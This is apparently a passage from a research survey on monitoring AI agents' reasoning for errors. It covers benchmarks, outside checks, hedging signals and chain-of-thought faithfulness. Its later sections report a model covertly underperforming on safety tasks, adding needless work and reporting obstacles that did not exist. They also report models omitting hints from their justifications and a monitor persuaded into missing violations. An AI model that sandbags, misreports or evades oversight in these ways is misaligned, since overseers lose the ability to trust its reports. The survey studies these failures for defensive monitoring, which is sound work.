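t* = min { t : step t is wrong, and correcting it makes the run succeed }

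In one example, a group of agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left out that film and included the one in eleventh place, so the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. The decisive error was at step 16, because step 12 contained no error and step 19 only repeated the mistake.

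Identifying the decisive step in a failed run is harder than finding the first false step, because it requires judging how the run would have gone if that step had been different. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels for failed runs as costly and often ambiguous, since choosing the decisive step may take considerable expertise.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the decisive step and the agent responsible. The paper compared three ways of using a language model as a judge: reading the whole record at once, reading it step by step, and repeatedly judging which half of the remaining record contains the error (binary search). A 2026 successor, Who&When Pro, uses runs in which researchers planted the errors. Deng and colleagues tested eight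 methods on Who&When and on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. The table shows five of the methods, all using GLM-5.2. AgentRx is the diagnosis system by Barke and colleagues.

| Method | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 18% | 69% | 70% |
| Step by step | 27% | 61% | 69% |
| Binary search | 32% | 61% | 64% |
| AgentRx | 39% | 68% | 68% |
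| DeFA | 53% | 72% | 80% |

DeFA, the system by Deng and colleagues, first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and whether later steps adopted or corrected it. A language model uses this map to choose the decisive step. Removing the links between errors while keeping the same candidate steps lowered accuracy on Who&When from 53 to 40 per cent.

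Who&When Pro may be easier because its runs tend to be shorter. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17 per cent of the time, though the other methods did worse. Length may also explain why reading step by step helped on Who&When but not in the physics experiment, where a typical flawed solution had 10 to 13 steps and a model could easily consider all of it at once.

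A single reading of the whole record does nearly as well as DeFA when answers within three steps of the correct one are accepted. That may be enough if a person will inspect that part of the record anyway. But a wider margin also makes it easier to be right by chance. When Yeadon and colleagues accepted answers within one step, the score expected from random placement rose more than the monitors' score did.

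All these methods start from a run that is known to have failed, so there is always an error to find. A live monitor must also detect whether there is an error at all, so it will probably do worse. *TRAIL* (2025) introduced a benchmark that avoids this problem by also including successful runs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on TRAIL's 148 records, in which annotators had marked 841 errors.

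The main measure was the share of a judge's flags that pointed to a marked error. When GPT-5.4 read whole records at once, 29 per cent of its flags were correct on research tasks and 7 per cent on coding tasks, which have much longer records. Nearly a quarter of the coding records were too long for its input. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 55 and 24 per cent in 2025, so newer models have not solved the problem. When Madvil and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assess each model call and tool call separately, its score rose to 82 per cent on research tasks and 86 per cent on coding tasks.

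These figures call for some caution because Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks and were testing their own company's framework. The measure also ignores missed errors, so a judge can score well by flagging only the obvious ones.

One of their examples shows why a monitor should also review the run as a whole. An agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video but invented them instead. The checks on individual calls caught the invention and a malformed tool call, but missed that the agent's searches had found nothing relevant and that it kept repeating failed attempts. The review of the whole run caught both of those problems but missed the malformed call.

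### Replacing judgement with an outside check

A monitor that is a language model may share the agent's mistaken beliefs. If a program can settle a claim, the program's result should replace the monitor's opinion. The monitor then has the easier job of picking out the claims to check. The telescope example below comes from Chen and colleagues, and the other examples are invented.

| Claim in the chain of thought | Outside check | What it cannot settle |
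|---|---|---|
| "The fix works." | Run the tests in a copy of the project | Faults that the tests do not cover |
| "Six tickets at £160 come to £860." | Do the sum in code | Whether this was the right sum to do |
| "The second server is idle." | Query the state with read-only access | Changes between the query and the action |
| "These four actions will reach the goal." | Run the plan through a validator | Errors in the formal model of the task |
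| "The Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992." | Search for sources | Disagreements between the sources |
| "So the second condition must hold too." | Test the inference with a logic solver | Mistakes in translating the text into logic |

When a task has no formal model for a validator to use, a monitor could almost always query the agent's environment instead. In the planning study by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, such queries could have exposed many of the unmet preconditions that the critic missed.

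An outside check can also help with missing constraints, the errors that Wang and colleagues' monitor was worst at catching. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, which has a language model list the conditions that a correct run should meet. For a travel booking, these might include the budget and the number of passengers. The system tests every step against the list and passes the results to a judge. AgentRx clearly beat the simpler methods on Who&When but not on Who&When Pro, so the benefit seems to depend on the task. It also depends on the model that writes the list, because any condition the model omits goes unchecked.

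### Helping people to diagnose errors

Some flags need a human decision, but a chain of thought with a hundred steps is slow to read. Chen and colleagues built an interactive tool, ReasonDiag, to help people review such chains. It splits the text into sentences and sets aside those with nothing to check. A language model then identifies which earlier sentences each remaining sentence depends on.

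The tool then checks factual claims against web sources and flags a claim if the sources conflict or if it finds none. To check an inference, a language model translates the sentence and its premises into formal logic, and a solver called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. The tool flags any inference that relies on an unstated assumption, even a small one.

The reviewer sees the steps as a row of circles, with red arcs running from each error to the later steps that depend on it. A second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries. Clicking a flagged step shows its premises or the evidence from the web, and the original text stays available alongside.

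In one case study, a mathematics student used the tool on a faulty subtraction with 97 steps. She started from the final answer and followed the red path back to its source. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column but then did not reduce that digit. In another case, a participant traced a wrong answer to baseball statistics that the model had first given with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated as fact.

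Chen and colleagues designed the tool to miss as few errors as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. On 13 chains of thought, it found an average of 80 per cent of the faulty sentences, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. Only 31 per cent of its flags were correct, against 43 per cent for GPT-5. That is too unreliable for deciding when to halt an agent, but the flags can help a person decide where to look. About 44 per cent of the false alarms arose because the tool wrongly flagged one step and then flagged the steps that followed from it. A reviewer who traces these false alarms back to the first step can dismiss them together.

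Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. They all used it, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse with plain text. One participant said that finding the root cause still took a fair amount of thought.

### Two lines from the account deletion

The monitor can apply the procedure to lines 2 and 4 of the invented trajectory in which an agent has to delete inactive customer accounts. Each line is one step, and the monitor sees the instruction and everything before that line. The confidence scores are also invented.

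| | Line 2 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Yes | Yes |
| Type | Calculation error | Premature conclusion |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Quotation | "Two years before 1 October 2026 is 1 October 2025" | "a filter on it will leave those accounts out" |
| Explanation | The correct date is 1 October 2024. | Nothing in the record shows that the column is complete and up to date. |
| Outside check | Calculate the date in code | Look up when someone last changed an entry in the column |
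| Response | Warn the agent | Log the flag and block any deletion until someone resolves it |

The calculation shows whether line 2 is correct, so the monitor's confidence no longer matters. The system sends the explanation to the agent, which can correct the date before it runs the count.

Whether line 4 counts as an error depends on the definition. Under the rules that Yeadon and colleagues used for physics, a plausible claim without support is not an error, so the monitor would let it pass. The monitor needs a stricter rule when an agent is about to delete records. The outside check would show that the list was last changed in 2024. That is a good reason to ask the legal team whether the list is out of date, though there may have been no new holds since then.

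The flag on line 4 must also stay open until the agent reaches the deletion at line 18. A monitor that followed Wang and colleagues' rule of judging only the current step, and kept no record of open flags, could approve line 18 without returning to the question about the column. The system therefore needs to keep a list of unresolved flags and check it before every action that is hard to undo.

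## Reading how the reasoning is worded

A monitor can check the content of a step, meaning whether it is true and follows from earlier steps. The wording may provide further evidence, for example when a hedge comes just before a weak assumption. People often draw such inferences from each other's words, and linguists have a well-developed theory of how they do it. The theory applies directly to the instructions a person gives an agent, but it is less clear that it applies to the text an agent writes for itself.

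### Grice and implied meaning

*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) summarises the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners assume speakers are cooperating with them. His cooperative principle begins "Make your conversational contribution such as is required", and its four maxims are to give as much information as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and orderly (Manner). When a speaker seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make the remark cooperative.

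In the earlier example, a colleague reports that some of the tests passed. If she has seen all the results, we can conclude that not every test passed, because a cooperative colleague would otherwise have written "all", which is just as short and more informative. Linguists call this conclusion an implicature. It is not part of the literal meaning, because in logic "some" means "at least one", so her report would be true even if every test had passed. She could therefore cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting herself.

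The inference also depends on what the colleague knows. If she had looked at only half of the results, the reader could infer nothing about the other half from "some".

### Whether a chain of thought is communication

A model writes its chain of thought for its own use, not for an ordinary listener. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Theater* that a monitor is at best a cooperative listener, while the reasoning model is not a cooperative speaker. A reward for correct answers favours relevant and well-supported text, so chains of thought tend to follow Grice's maxims of Relation and Quality. But it gives the model no reason to be brief or clear, or to write down promptly that it has settled on an answer, so chains of thought often break the maxims of Quantity and Manner.

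This matters most for omissions. Readers rely on the maxim of Quantity when they infer "not all" from "some", and also when they infer that a writer who doesn't mention a check didn't make one. If training does little to support Quantity, omissions from a model's reasoning are weaker evidence than what it writes.

The wording of a model's reasoning may reveal errors even if the model isn't trying to communicate its uncertainty. Models learned to write from human text, in which people hedge when they are unsure, and training may have carried this pattern over. A hedge could therefore be a sign of a weak step, provided that hedges and errors occur together in that model's text, which researchers can measure.

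The table lists six signals that a monitor could use. The examples are invented.

| Signal | Example | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The column is probably up to date." | The plan relies on something the model hasn't established. | Some models hedge constantly, and many errors carry no hedge. |
| Stated confidence | "I'm 95 per cent sure this is the right file." | How likely the step is to be right | Models can be confidently wrong. |
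| Backtracking | "Wait, the limit applies to each order." | The model has found a mistake. | "Wait" often introduces a routine re-check that changes nothing. |
| Restated goal | "So I need to remove the old accounts." | How the model understands the instruction, and which conditions it has dropped | A short paraphrase may be harmless. |
| Unexplained skip | "The total is within budget." (with no sum) | A missing check or an unstated assumption | The model may have done an easy step without writing it out. |
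| Justification after the decision | "I'll use the first server. It also has more memory." | The stated reasons did not produce the decision. | The decision may be right and the reasons true. |

### Hedges and stated confidence

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted hedges, such as "maybe", and checking phrases, such as "let me check", in the reasoning of seven models. They combined the counts into one score:

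hedge-to-verify ratio = h / (v + 1)

where h is the number of hedges and v is the number of checking phrases. The ratio is high when a model expresses doubt and does little to resolve it.

The models answered 5,455 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the chains of thought contained no hedges, and 96 per cent of those ended in a correct answer. The models were right about 80 per cent of the time overall, so roughly three-quarters of the chains with hedges also ended in a correct answer. A hedge is therefore a reason to look more closely at the reasoning, but not enough to conclude that the answer is wrong.

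The researchers re-examined the 54 hedge-free chains marked wrong and found the model at fault in only eight. Most of the others had faulty answer keys or labels. This correction raised the share of hedge-free chains counted as correct from 96.1 to 99.4 per cent. But it left every chain marked right unchanged, so the higher figure is probably too favourable.

Given one right and one wrong answer, the ratio would identify the wrong one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model's stated confidence did about as well, and the two together reached 79 per cent. For the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, stated confidence was weak, and adding it to the ratio made the score worse.

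Models differ so much in how they write that Pandey and colleagues built a separate word list for each, using 90 of its chains of thought. Even so, 53 per cent of the chains from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges, compared with less than 1 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only seven of Gemini's chains had no hedges, and three of those were wrong. These two models and Grok 4.1 Fast supplied only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out hedges from the original.

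Counting hedging words from a list can also include words that don't express doubt about a step. The list in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) includes "approximately", "typically" and "may", which are often part of an accurate description of the world. If an instruction mentions accounts that may be on hold and the agent repeats the phrase, a word counter records a hedge. A language model that reads the sentence in context can identify the phrase as a repetition of the instruction.

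Phrases about the model's own thinking may be a warning too. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports that when models classified classroom talk, both tentative words and phrases such as "I think" and "I realize" were more common in incorrect reasoning. The paper suggests that models use them as filler when they lack a clear argument. Harder cases could also cause both the phrases and the errors.

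Hedges in final answers are much less useful for detecting errors than hedges in the reasoning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 25 per cent of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11 per cent of right ones, and hedging separated the two only slightly better than chance. A monitor that reads only an agent's final report therefore misses most of the information that hedges provide.

The same study has evidence on unexplained skips, from questions that left out a detail needed to answer them, such as which person or thing the question was about. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and 52 per cent were wrong. A model first stated what it had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471. It is better for an agent's monitor to work out which facts a step needs than to wait for the agent to say that it is guessing.

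Hedges also affect the people who review an agent's work. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to all of an AI worker's wrong statements and none of its correct ones. People's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59 to 34 per cent, with no significant change for the correct ones. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, some errors had no hedge, and acceptance of those errors rose from 56 to 62 per cent. Reviewers may trust an unhedged mistake more when they have seen hedges elsewhere.

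### When the text lags behind the belief

A justification written after the decision is hard to recognise from the text, because the model may write as if it were still deciding. Boppana and colleagues tested for this by comparing the chain of thought with the model's activations in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps of reasoning.

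The researchers tried to predict the model's final answer from successively longer portions of its chain of thought, using three methods:

- A probe read the activations and gave a probability for each of the four options. The researchers treated this as the model's belief.
- In forced answering, they cut the chain short and made the same model answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and named the answer the model was leaning towards. If the text didn't yet favour an answer, the monitor could decline to name one. Its prompt told it not to solve the question itself.

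If the probe can identify the answer long before the monitor can, the model has settled on an answer without writing that it has. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning that follows "performative".

A probe might solve the questions itself instead of detecting the model's belief. To test this, the researchers trained another probe on random labels. It scored 28 per cent, which is about chance. The real probe for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 88 per cent across all positions in the MMLU-Redux chains.

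The next table compares how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near zero means the text and the model's belief developed together. A large value means the model already held the belief before the monitor detected it.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
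| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The text lagged behind the probe mostly on the easier questions. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked to explain the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90 per cent confident of the final answer before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times without changing the probe's confidence. Smaller models from the same family showed less of a gap on MMLU-Redux, probably because the questions were harder for them. The GPT-OSS result on the science questions is less certain, because the probe was trained on MMLU-Redux and averaged only 51 per cent there.

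The lag affects how an error monitor should respond to a flag. If an agent compares three servers after it has settled on one, correcting a mistake in the comparison may not change its choice, so the monitor should send the agent back to the evidence for the decision itself. The lag also makes skipped steps harder to interpret, because a model that shows no working for an easy step may already know the result. Neither model in the study was working as an agent, so how often the lag occurs before a tool call is still unknown.

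### Whether reversals are real

The researchers also used Gemini to label the steps at which a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered earlier reasoning. If models wrote these reversals only for show, the reversals should be just as common when the model was sure of its answer throughout.

Reversals were about half as common in chains where the probe's confidence started at 90 per cent or more and never fell below that level. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains fit this description, and they had 2.0 reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. The paper's abstract describes reversals as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is stronger than these numbers support. Harder questions may also explain some of the difference, since they would both lower confidence and produce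 more reversals.

Reversals were a poor guide to when the model's belief changed. The researchers looked for a shift of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer within ten steps of a reversal. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. The pattern also varied with the model and the length of the window. A reversal can suggest that a question was difficult for the model, but it doesn't reliably mark the step where the difficulty arose.

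Counting the word "wait" is even less informative. It made up about 97 per cent of the reflection markers that *From Emergence to Control* (2025) detected in DeepSeek-R1's output. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that reopens the reasoning from one that introduces a double-check after the model has reached its answer. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), "wait" and "but" are among the most frequent markers both before and after a model commits to an answer.

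*First Try Matters* (2025) found that when models re-checked their answers to mathematics problems, they confirmed the previous answer more than 90 per cent of the time, whether it was right or wrong. They also re-checked more on easier problems. A monitor that treated every "wait" as a sign of trouble would therefore raise many of its alarms on easier problems, where errors are least likely.

The text after the "wait" is more useful, because a monitor can check any new fact or calculation in it. If there is none, the monitor has nothing to check. In one chain that Boppana and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3. It reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer based on Python 2, then noticed the version in the question and changed its answer. The probe's reading changed at about the same time as the text. This reversal cites a condition that the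 model had overlooked, so a monitor can check that the condition is in the question and that later steps are consistent with it.

### How longer thinking changes the reading of an instruction

An agent also has to interpret instructions from someone who probably expects cooperation. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how extra thinking affects this interpretation. They varied how much 40 open and seven closed reasoning models thought before answering.

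In a typical item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model must decide whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. A "yes" answer reflects the pragmatic reading of "some", and a "no" answer reflects the literal one. Similar items tested whether the model took "or" to mean "not both".

Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. Four read them less literally, five showed no significant change, and one shifted in only one answer format. With Qwen3-32B, thinking lowered the share of pragmatic readings by 51 percentage points for "some" and 47 for "or". The changes were smaller for the newer Qwen3.8-27B, at 14 points for "some" and 22 for "or" on a larger set of items.

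Results for the closed models were mixed. GPT-5 became more literal at high effort, by 21 points for "some" and 19 for "or". GPT-5.4 shifted clearly only on "or". Two Claude models seemed to become more pragmatic when they answered yes or no, but not when they chose among three descriptions of how the statements were related.

The answer format affected some open models as well. When Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, thinking made Qwen3-8B more pragmatic. With thinking, the model still became more literal in the three-way choice, where a preference for "yes" or "no" could not affect the result. The evidence that thinking makes models more literal is strong for most open models, but the size of the effect depends on how researchers ask the question.

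After thinking, many models were better at understanding implicatures that depend on the context and not on a particular word, as when someone answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves". Thinking seems to have made the models worse only at the implied meaning of words that also have a precise meaning in logic.

To find out where the reading changed, Kou and colleagues cut each chain of thought after a set number of tokens and made the model answer from what it had written so far. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic reading of "some" in 36 per cent of cases. After 128 tokens the share was 52 per cent, and by the end it had fallen to 1 per cent. In two-thirds of the chains, the model gave the pragmatic answer at at least one early cut but ended with the literal one. With Qwen3-32B, the share also fell later in the reasoning, but it didn't rise first.

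Cutting the chain shows what answer the text so far would lead to, but not what the model privately understands. The complete text can still reveal the change. In one published example, a model was asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. It wrote that the sentence might not be the most precise description, then added that the question asks "if it's a good way, not if it's the best". The model considered the ordinary objection, then set it aside by restating the question more narrowly.

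An agent that did this with an instruction could cause damage. Suppose an administrator tells an agent to restart the main database or the backup database to free some memory. She means only one, because the website needs the other. The agent might first plan to restart one, then write that "or" is true when both parts are true, and restart both. Kou and colleagues didn't test agents, so this example is an extrapolation from their results. The monitor would have a good chance of catching the mistake, because the agent writes out its new interpretation before acting on it.

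A monitor that is itself a reasoning model may make the same literal shift. One precaution is to have it list the plausible readings of the instruction before it sees the agent's reasoning. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, found that language models were good at proposing alternative meanings and expressions but less reliable at judging them by formal measures from linguistic theory. This suggests asking the monitor what else the instruction could mean rather than which of Grice's maxims a sentence breaks.

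Describing the maxims in the prompt may also help. When Sato and colleagues did so, accuracy on questions about implied meaning rose by up to 9.6 percentage points. They used older models and human conversations, so the gain may not carry over to a current monitor.

### The line on legal holds

In the invented account-deletion trajectory, the agent is told that some accounts may be under legal hold, and it writes that "some" means only a handful. The agent reads too much into the word, which is the opposite of the literal shift. Grice's theory supports at most the inference from "some" to "not all", and even that is doubtful here, because "may" suggests that whoever wrote the instruction hasn't checked.

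Kou and colleagues found that models often overlook this last point. They wrote scenarios in which a speaker had checked either all or only part of a group of objects. In the 24 scenarios they reviewed, a panel of experts judged "some" misleading whenever it described a whole group that the speaker had fully checked, and acceptable whenever the speaker had checked only part. After thinking, Qwen3-32B hardly distinguished the two situations, with a gap of 4 percentage points. GPT-OSS 120B did distinguish them, but its gap narrowed from 84 points at low effort to 63 at high effort.

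A literal reading would have been safer for the accounts, because it leaves open that all of them may be on hold, but the pragmatic reading was the safe one for the databases. A monitor therefore has to consider what the writer probably knew and what would happen under each reading, rather than always preferring one kind.

The wording helps the monitor find the error, because a phrase such as "'Some' means" marks an interpretation that the monitor can compare with the instruction. The monitor bases its verdict on the content of the reasoning. Even if only a handful of accounts were on hold, the agent would still need the list to avoid deleting them, so its conclusion would not follow from its own interpretation.

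### How far wording should move a verdict

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much weight a signal deserves:

odds of an error after seeing the signal = odds before × (share of errors with the signal / share of sound cases with the signal)

In *Wrong with Confidence*, 24.7 per cent of wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of right ones contained a hedge, so a hedge multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.2. If the monitor had put the chance of an error at 10 per cent, a hedge would raise it to about 20 per cent, and the absence of one would lower it only to about 9 per cent. These figures come from final answers, so a developer would have to measure the equivalent for an agent's steps. Pandey and colleagues found that a chain of thought with no hedges at all was stronger evidence that the answer was right, but their models only answered multiple-choice questions, with no tools or side effects.

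The monitor should therefore use wording to decide which steps to check first and how closely, but base its verdict on the content or an outside check. The earlier stopping rule, which compares the chance of an error with the effort of checking, shows when a hedge alone can change what the monitor does. For the permanent deletion, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.04 per cent. Even at the most favourable figure for reasoning without hedges, 99.4 per cent correct, the chance of an error is 15 times that threshold, so the step needs a check however confident the wording is. The wrong date in that trajectory, for example, appears without any hedge. For the sorted sales reports, the threshold is 80 per cent, so a hedge that doubles the risk from 10 to 20 per cent isn't enough to justify interrupting the agent.

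A hedge can change the monitor's decision when the risk is already close to the threshold. If the accounts had a backup, the threshold would be 10 per cent, and a hedge could raise the estimated risk from 6 to 12 per cent. The monitor should then pause the agent, check the step, and report an error only if the check finds one.

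## Guarding against reasoning that misleads the monitor

Checking the steps or wording of a chain of thought works only if the text is a reasonably accurate account of what the agent did and why. The text can mislead a monitor by omission, when it leaves out something that drove the decision. For example, an agent might pick a supplier because a web page recommended it, then write only about price and delivery times. The text can also mislead by persuasion, when it leaves out nothing important but makes a bad step look sound. The agent might write that the order must be acceptable because the customer never ruled out this supplier, and the monitor may accept that excuse.

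Omission is a reason to collect more evidence about the agent. Persuasion is a reason to give the agent's own account less weight.

### The hint test

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer or action. No one can judge this from the text alone, so researchers plant a cause and then look for it in the text. The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
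2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

If a model answers B, then switches to C after reading that a professor favours C, the hint probably caused the change. If the chain of thought contains general arguments for C but no mention of the professor, the test counts it as unfaithful.

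The best-known results date from April 2025, when Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25 per cent of the cases in which it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, as the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) recounts. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up false justifications for these answers and did not mention the hints. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

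The hint test is relevant to honest errors because a model can follow a bad hint without any harmful aim. A coding agent might take a time limit from an outdated comment in a file, then justify the number with general reasons. A monitor could still detect that the number is wrong, but the reasoning would not show that it came from the comment. The monitor therefore could not tell the agent to ignore the comment, and the agent might repeat the mistake.

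### Unfaithful and incomplete reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (ACL 2026), argue that the hint test sets the wrong standard. A model's computation is spread across many parts of the network, and any written account has to compress it. An account that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result that models often switch their answers without mentioning the hint they were given. Three small models answered multi-step reasoning questions with one of three hints: a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, a tag in the metadata, or black squares beside the suggested option. In every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80 per cent of the switched answers had a chain of thought that did not mention the hint. Almost none of the chains mentioned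 the metadata or the black squares. A language model judged whether each chain mentioned the hint, and its judgements matched the researchers' own labels 80 per cent of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other measures to the chains that had failed the hint test.

| Measure | What the researchers change | When the chain counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | They add a hint to the question. | The answer switches to the hinted one and the chain mentions the hint. |
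| Filler tokens | They replace the whole chain with three dots. | The answer changes. |
| Unlearning | They train the model to forget one step, then ask for an answer without a chain. | The answer changes for at least one of the steps. |

The filler-token measure tests whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, while the unlearning measure tests whether a written step matches something the model relies on even when it answers without writing. The unlearning measure works only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought.

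Many of the failed chains passed one of these measures. With filler tokens, the share that passed exceeded 20 per cent in many settings and reached 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. With unlearning, at least half of that model's eligible chains passed, regardless of the questions or hint used. Another model, gemma-3-4b-it, did better with filler tokens and worse with unlearning, so the choice of measure affects which model looks more faithful.

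Failures on the filler-token measure also matter to a monitor because they suggest that correcting a step may not change what the agent does. If replacing the reasoning text with three dots leaves the answer unchanged, the answer did not depend on that text. Boppana and colleagues described a similar problem in models that keep reasoning after they have settled on an answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model that omits a hint once would mention it on another attempt. They generated 128 chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

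faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of chains that ended in the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, extra attempts made little difference. The researchers suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, unlike a formatting cue.

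This measure can give too favourable an impression, because it rises with k whenever some chains mention the hint. If 10 chains out of 100 mention it, a single chain has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, but a set of 16 has an 84 per cent chance of including at least one mention. A monitor of a live agent normally has only the one chain that led to the action, so the 10 per cent is the relevant figure. The difference between the hints is more useful, because it suggests that a monitor has some chance of reading about a person's advice but very little chance of reading about a formatting cue.

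The paper's strongest point for error monitoring is that a chain of thought could carry some of a hint's influence on the answer without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found this using causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through the chain from the part that bypasses it. In an invented example, a model has to name the best electrical conductor among iron, copper and silver, and a hint favours copper. The model writes several true sentences about copper wiring, never considers silver, and answers copper. The monitor can detect that omission even though it cannot see the hint.

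Omissions from a model's reasoning are a bigger problem when monitoring for bad intent than for errors, because a monitor can often find a faulty step without knowing why the model took it, but needs the reason to detect bad intent. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that every chain of thought is faithful. Their main experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but they report that the findings also hold for larger models and models trained to reason.

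### What newer models can leave out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from these tests that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

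This result means that an agent could now make an honest error in a fairly long calculation and write down only the answer. By the working-memory argument, a model has to write out its reasoning only when a problem is too hard to solve otherwise, and models can now solve harder problems without writing. However, the test shows only what a model can leave out, so we still don't know what it usually leaves out when it is free to write.

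AISI also told models to omit particular content from their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. This finding is more relevant to concealment than to honest error. It covers only models that were explicitly instructed to omit content, and AISI gives no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

One case at OpenAI is hard to classify as error or misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed the model doing poor work on safety tasks. It added unnecessary preparation, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour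 as misalignment.

The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the prompt presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was presented as capabilities research. Marcus Williams, also quoted in the post, sees no evidence of a strategy. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds the tasks dubious but avoids refusing them openly.

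When an agent reports an obstacle that does not exist, a monitor that looks for intent may have little evidence to use, but one that looks for errors has more. The report is false whatever the agent's motive, and the tool results may show this.

### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

AISI has also found a case in which a monitor did worse when it could read the agent's chain of thought. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored runs by GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 per cent of the runs that contained a violation when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. The test counted only violations, although AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes among the things monitoring should detect.

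Suppose that the monitor judged the same 100 violations both times. The chain of thought may have helped it catch some that it had missed before, so let r be the number it gained and l the number it lost:

51 = 19 − r + l

Since r is at most 19, l must be between 32 and 51. The monitor had caught 81 violations from the actions alone, so it let through at least 32 of these, or about two in five, when it could also see the reasoning.

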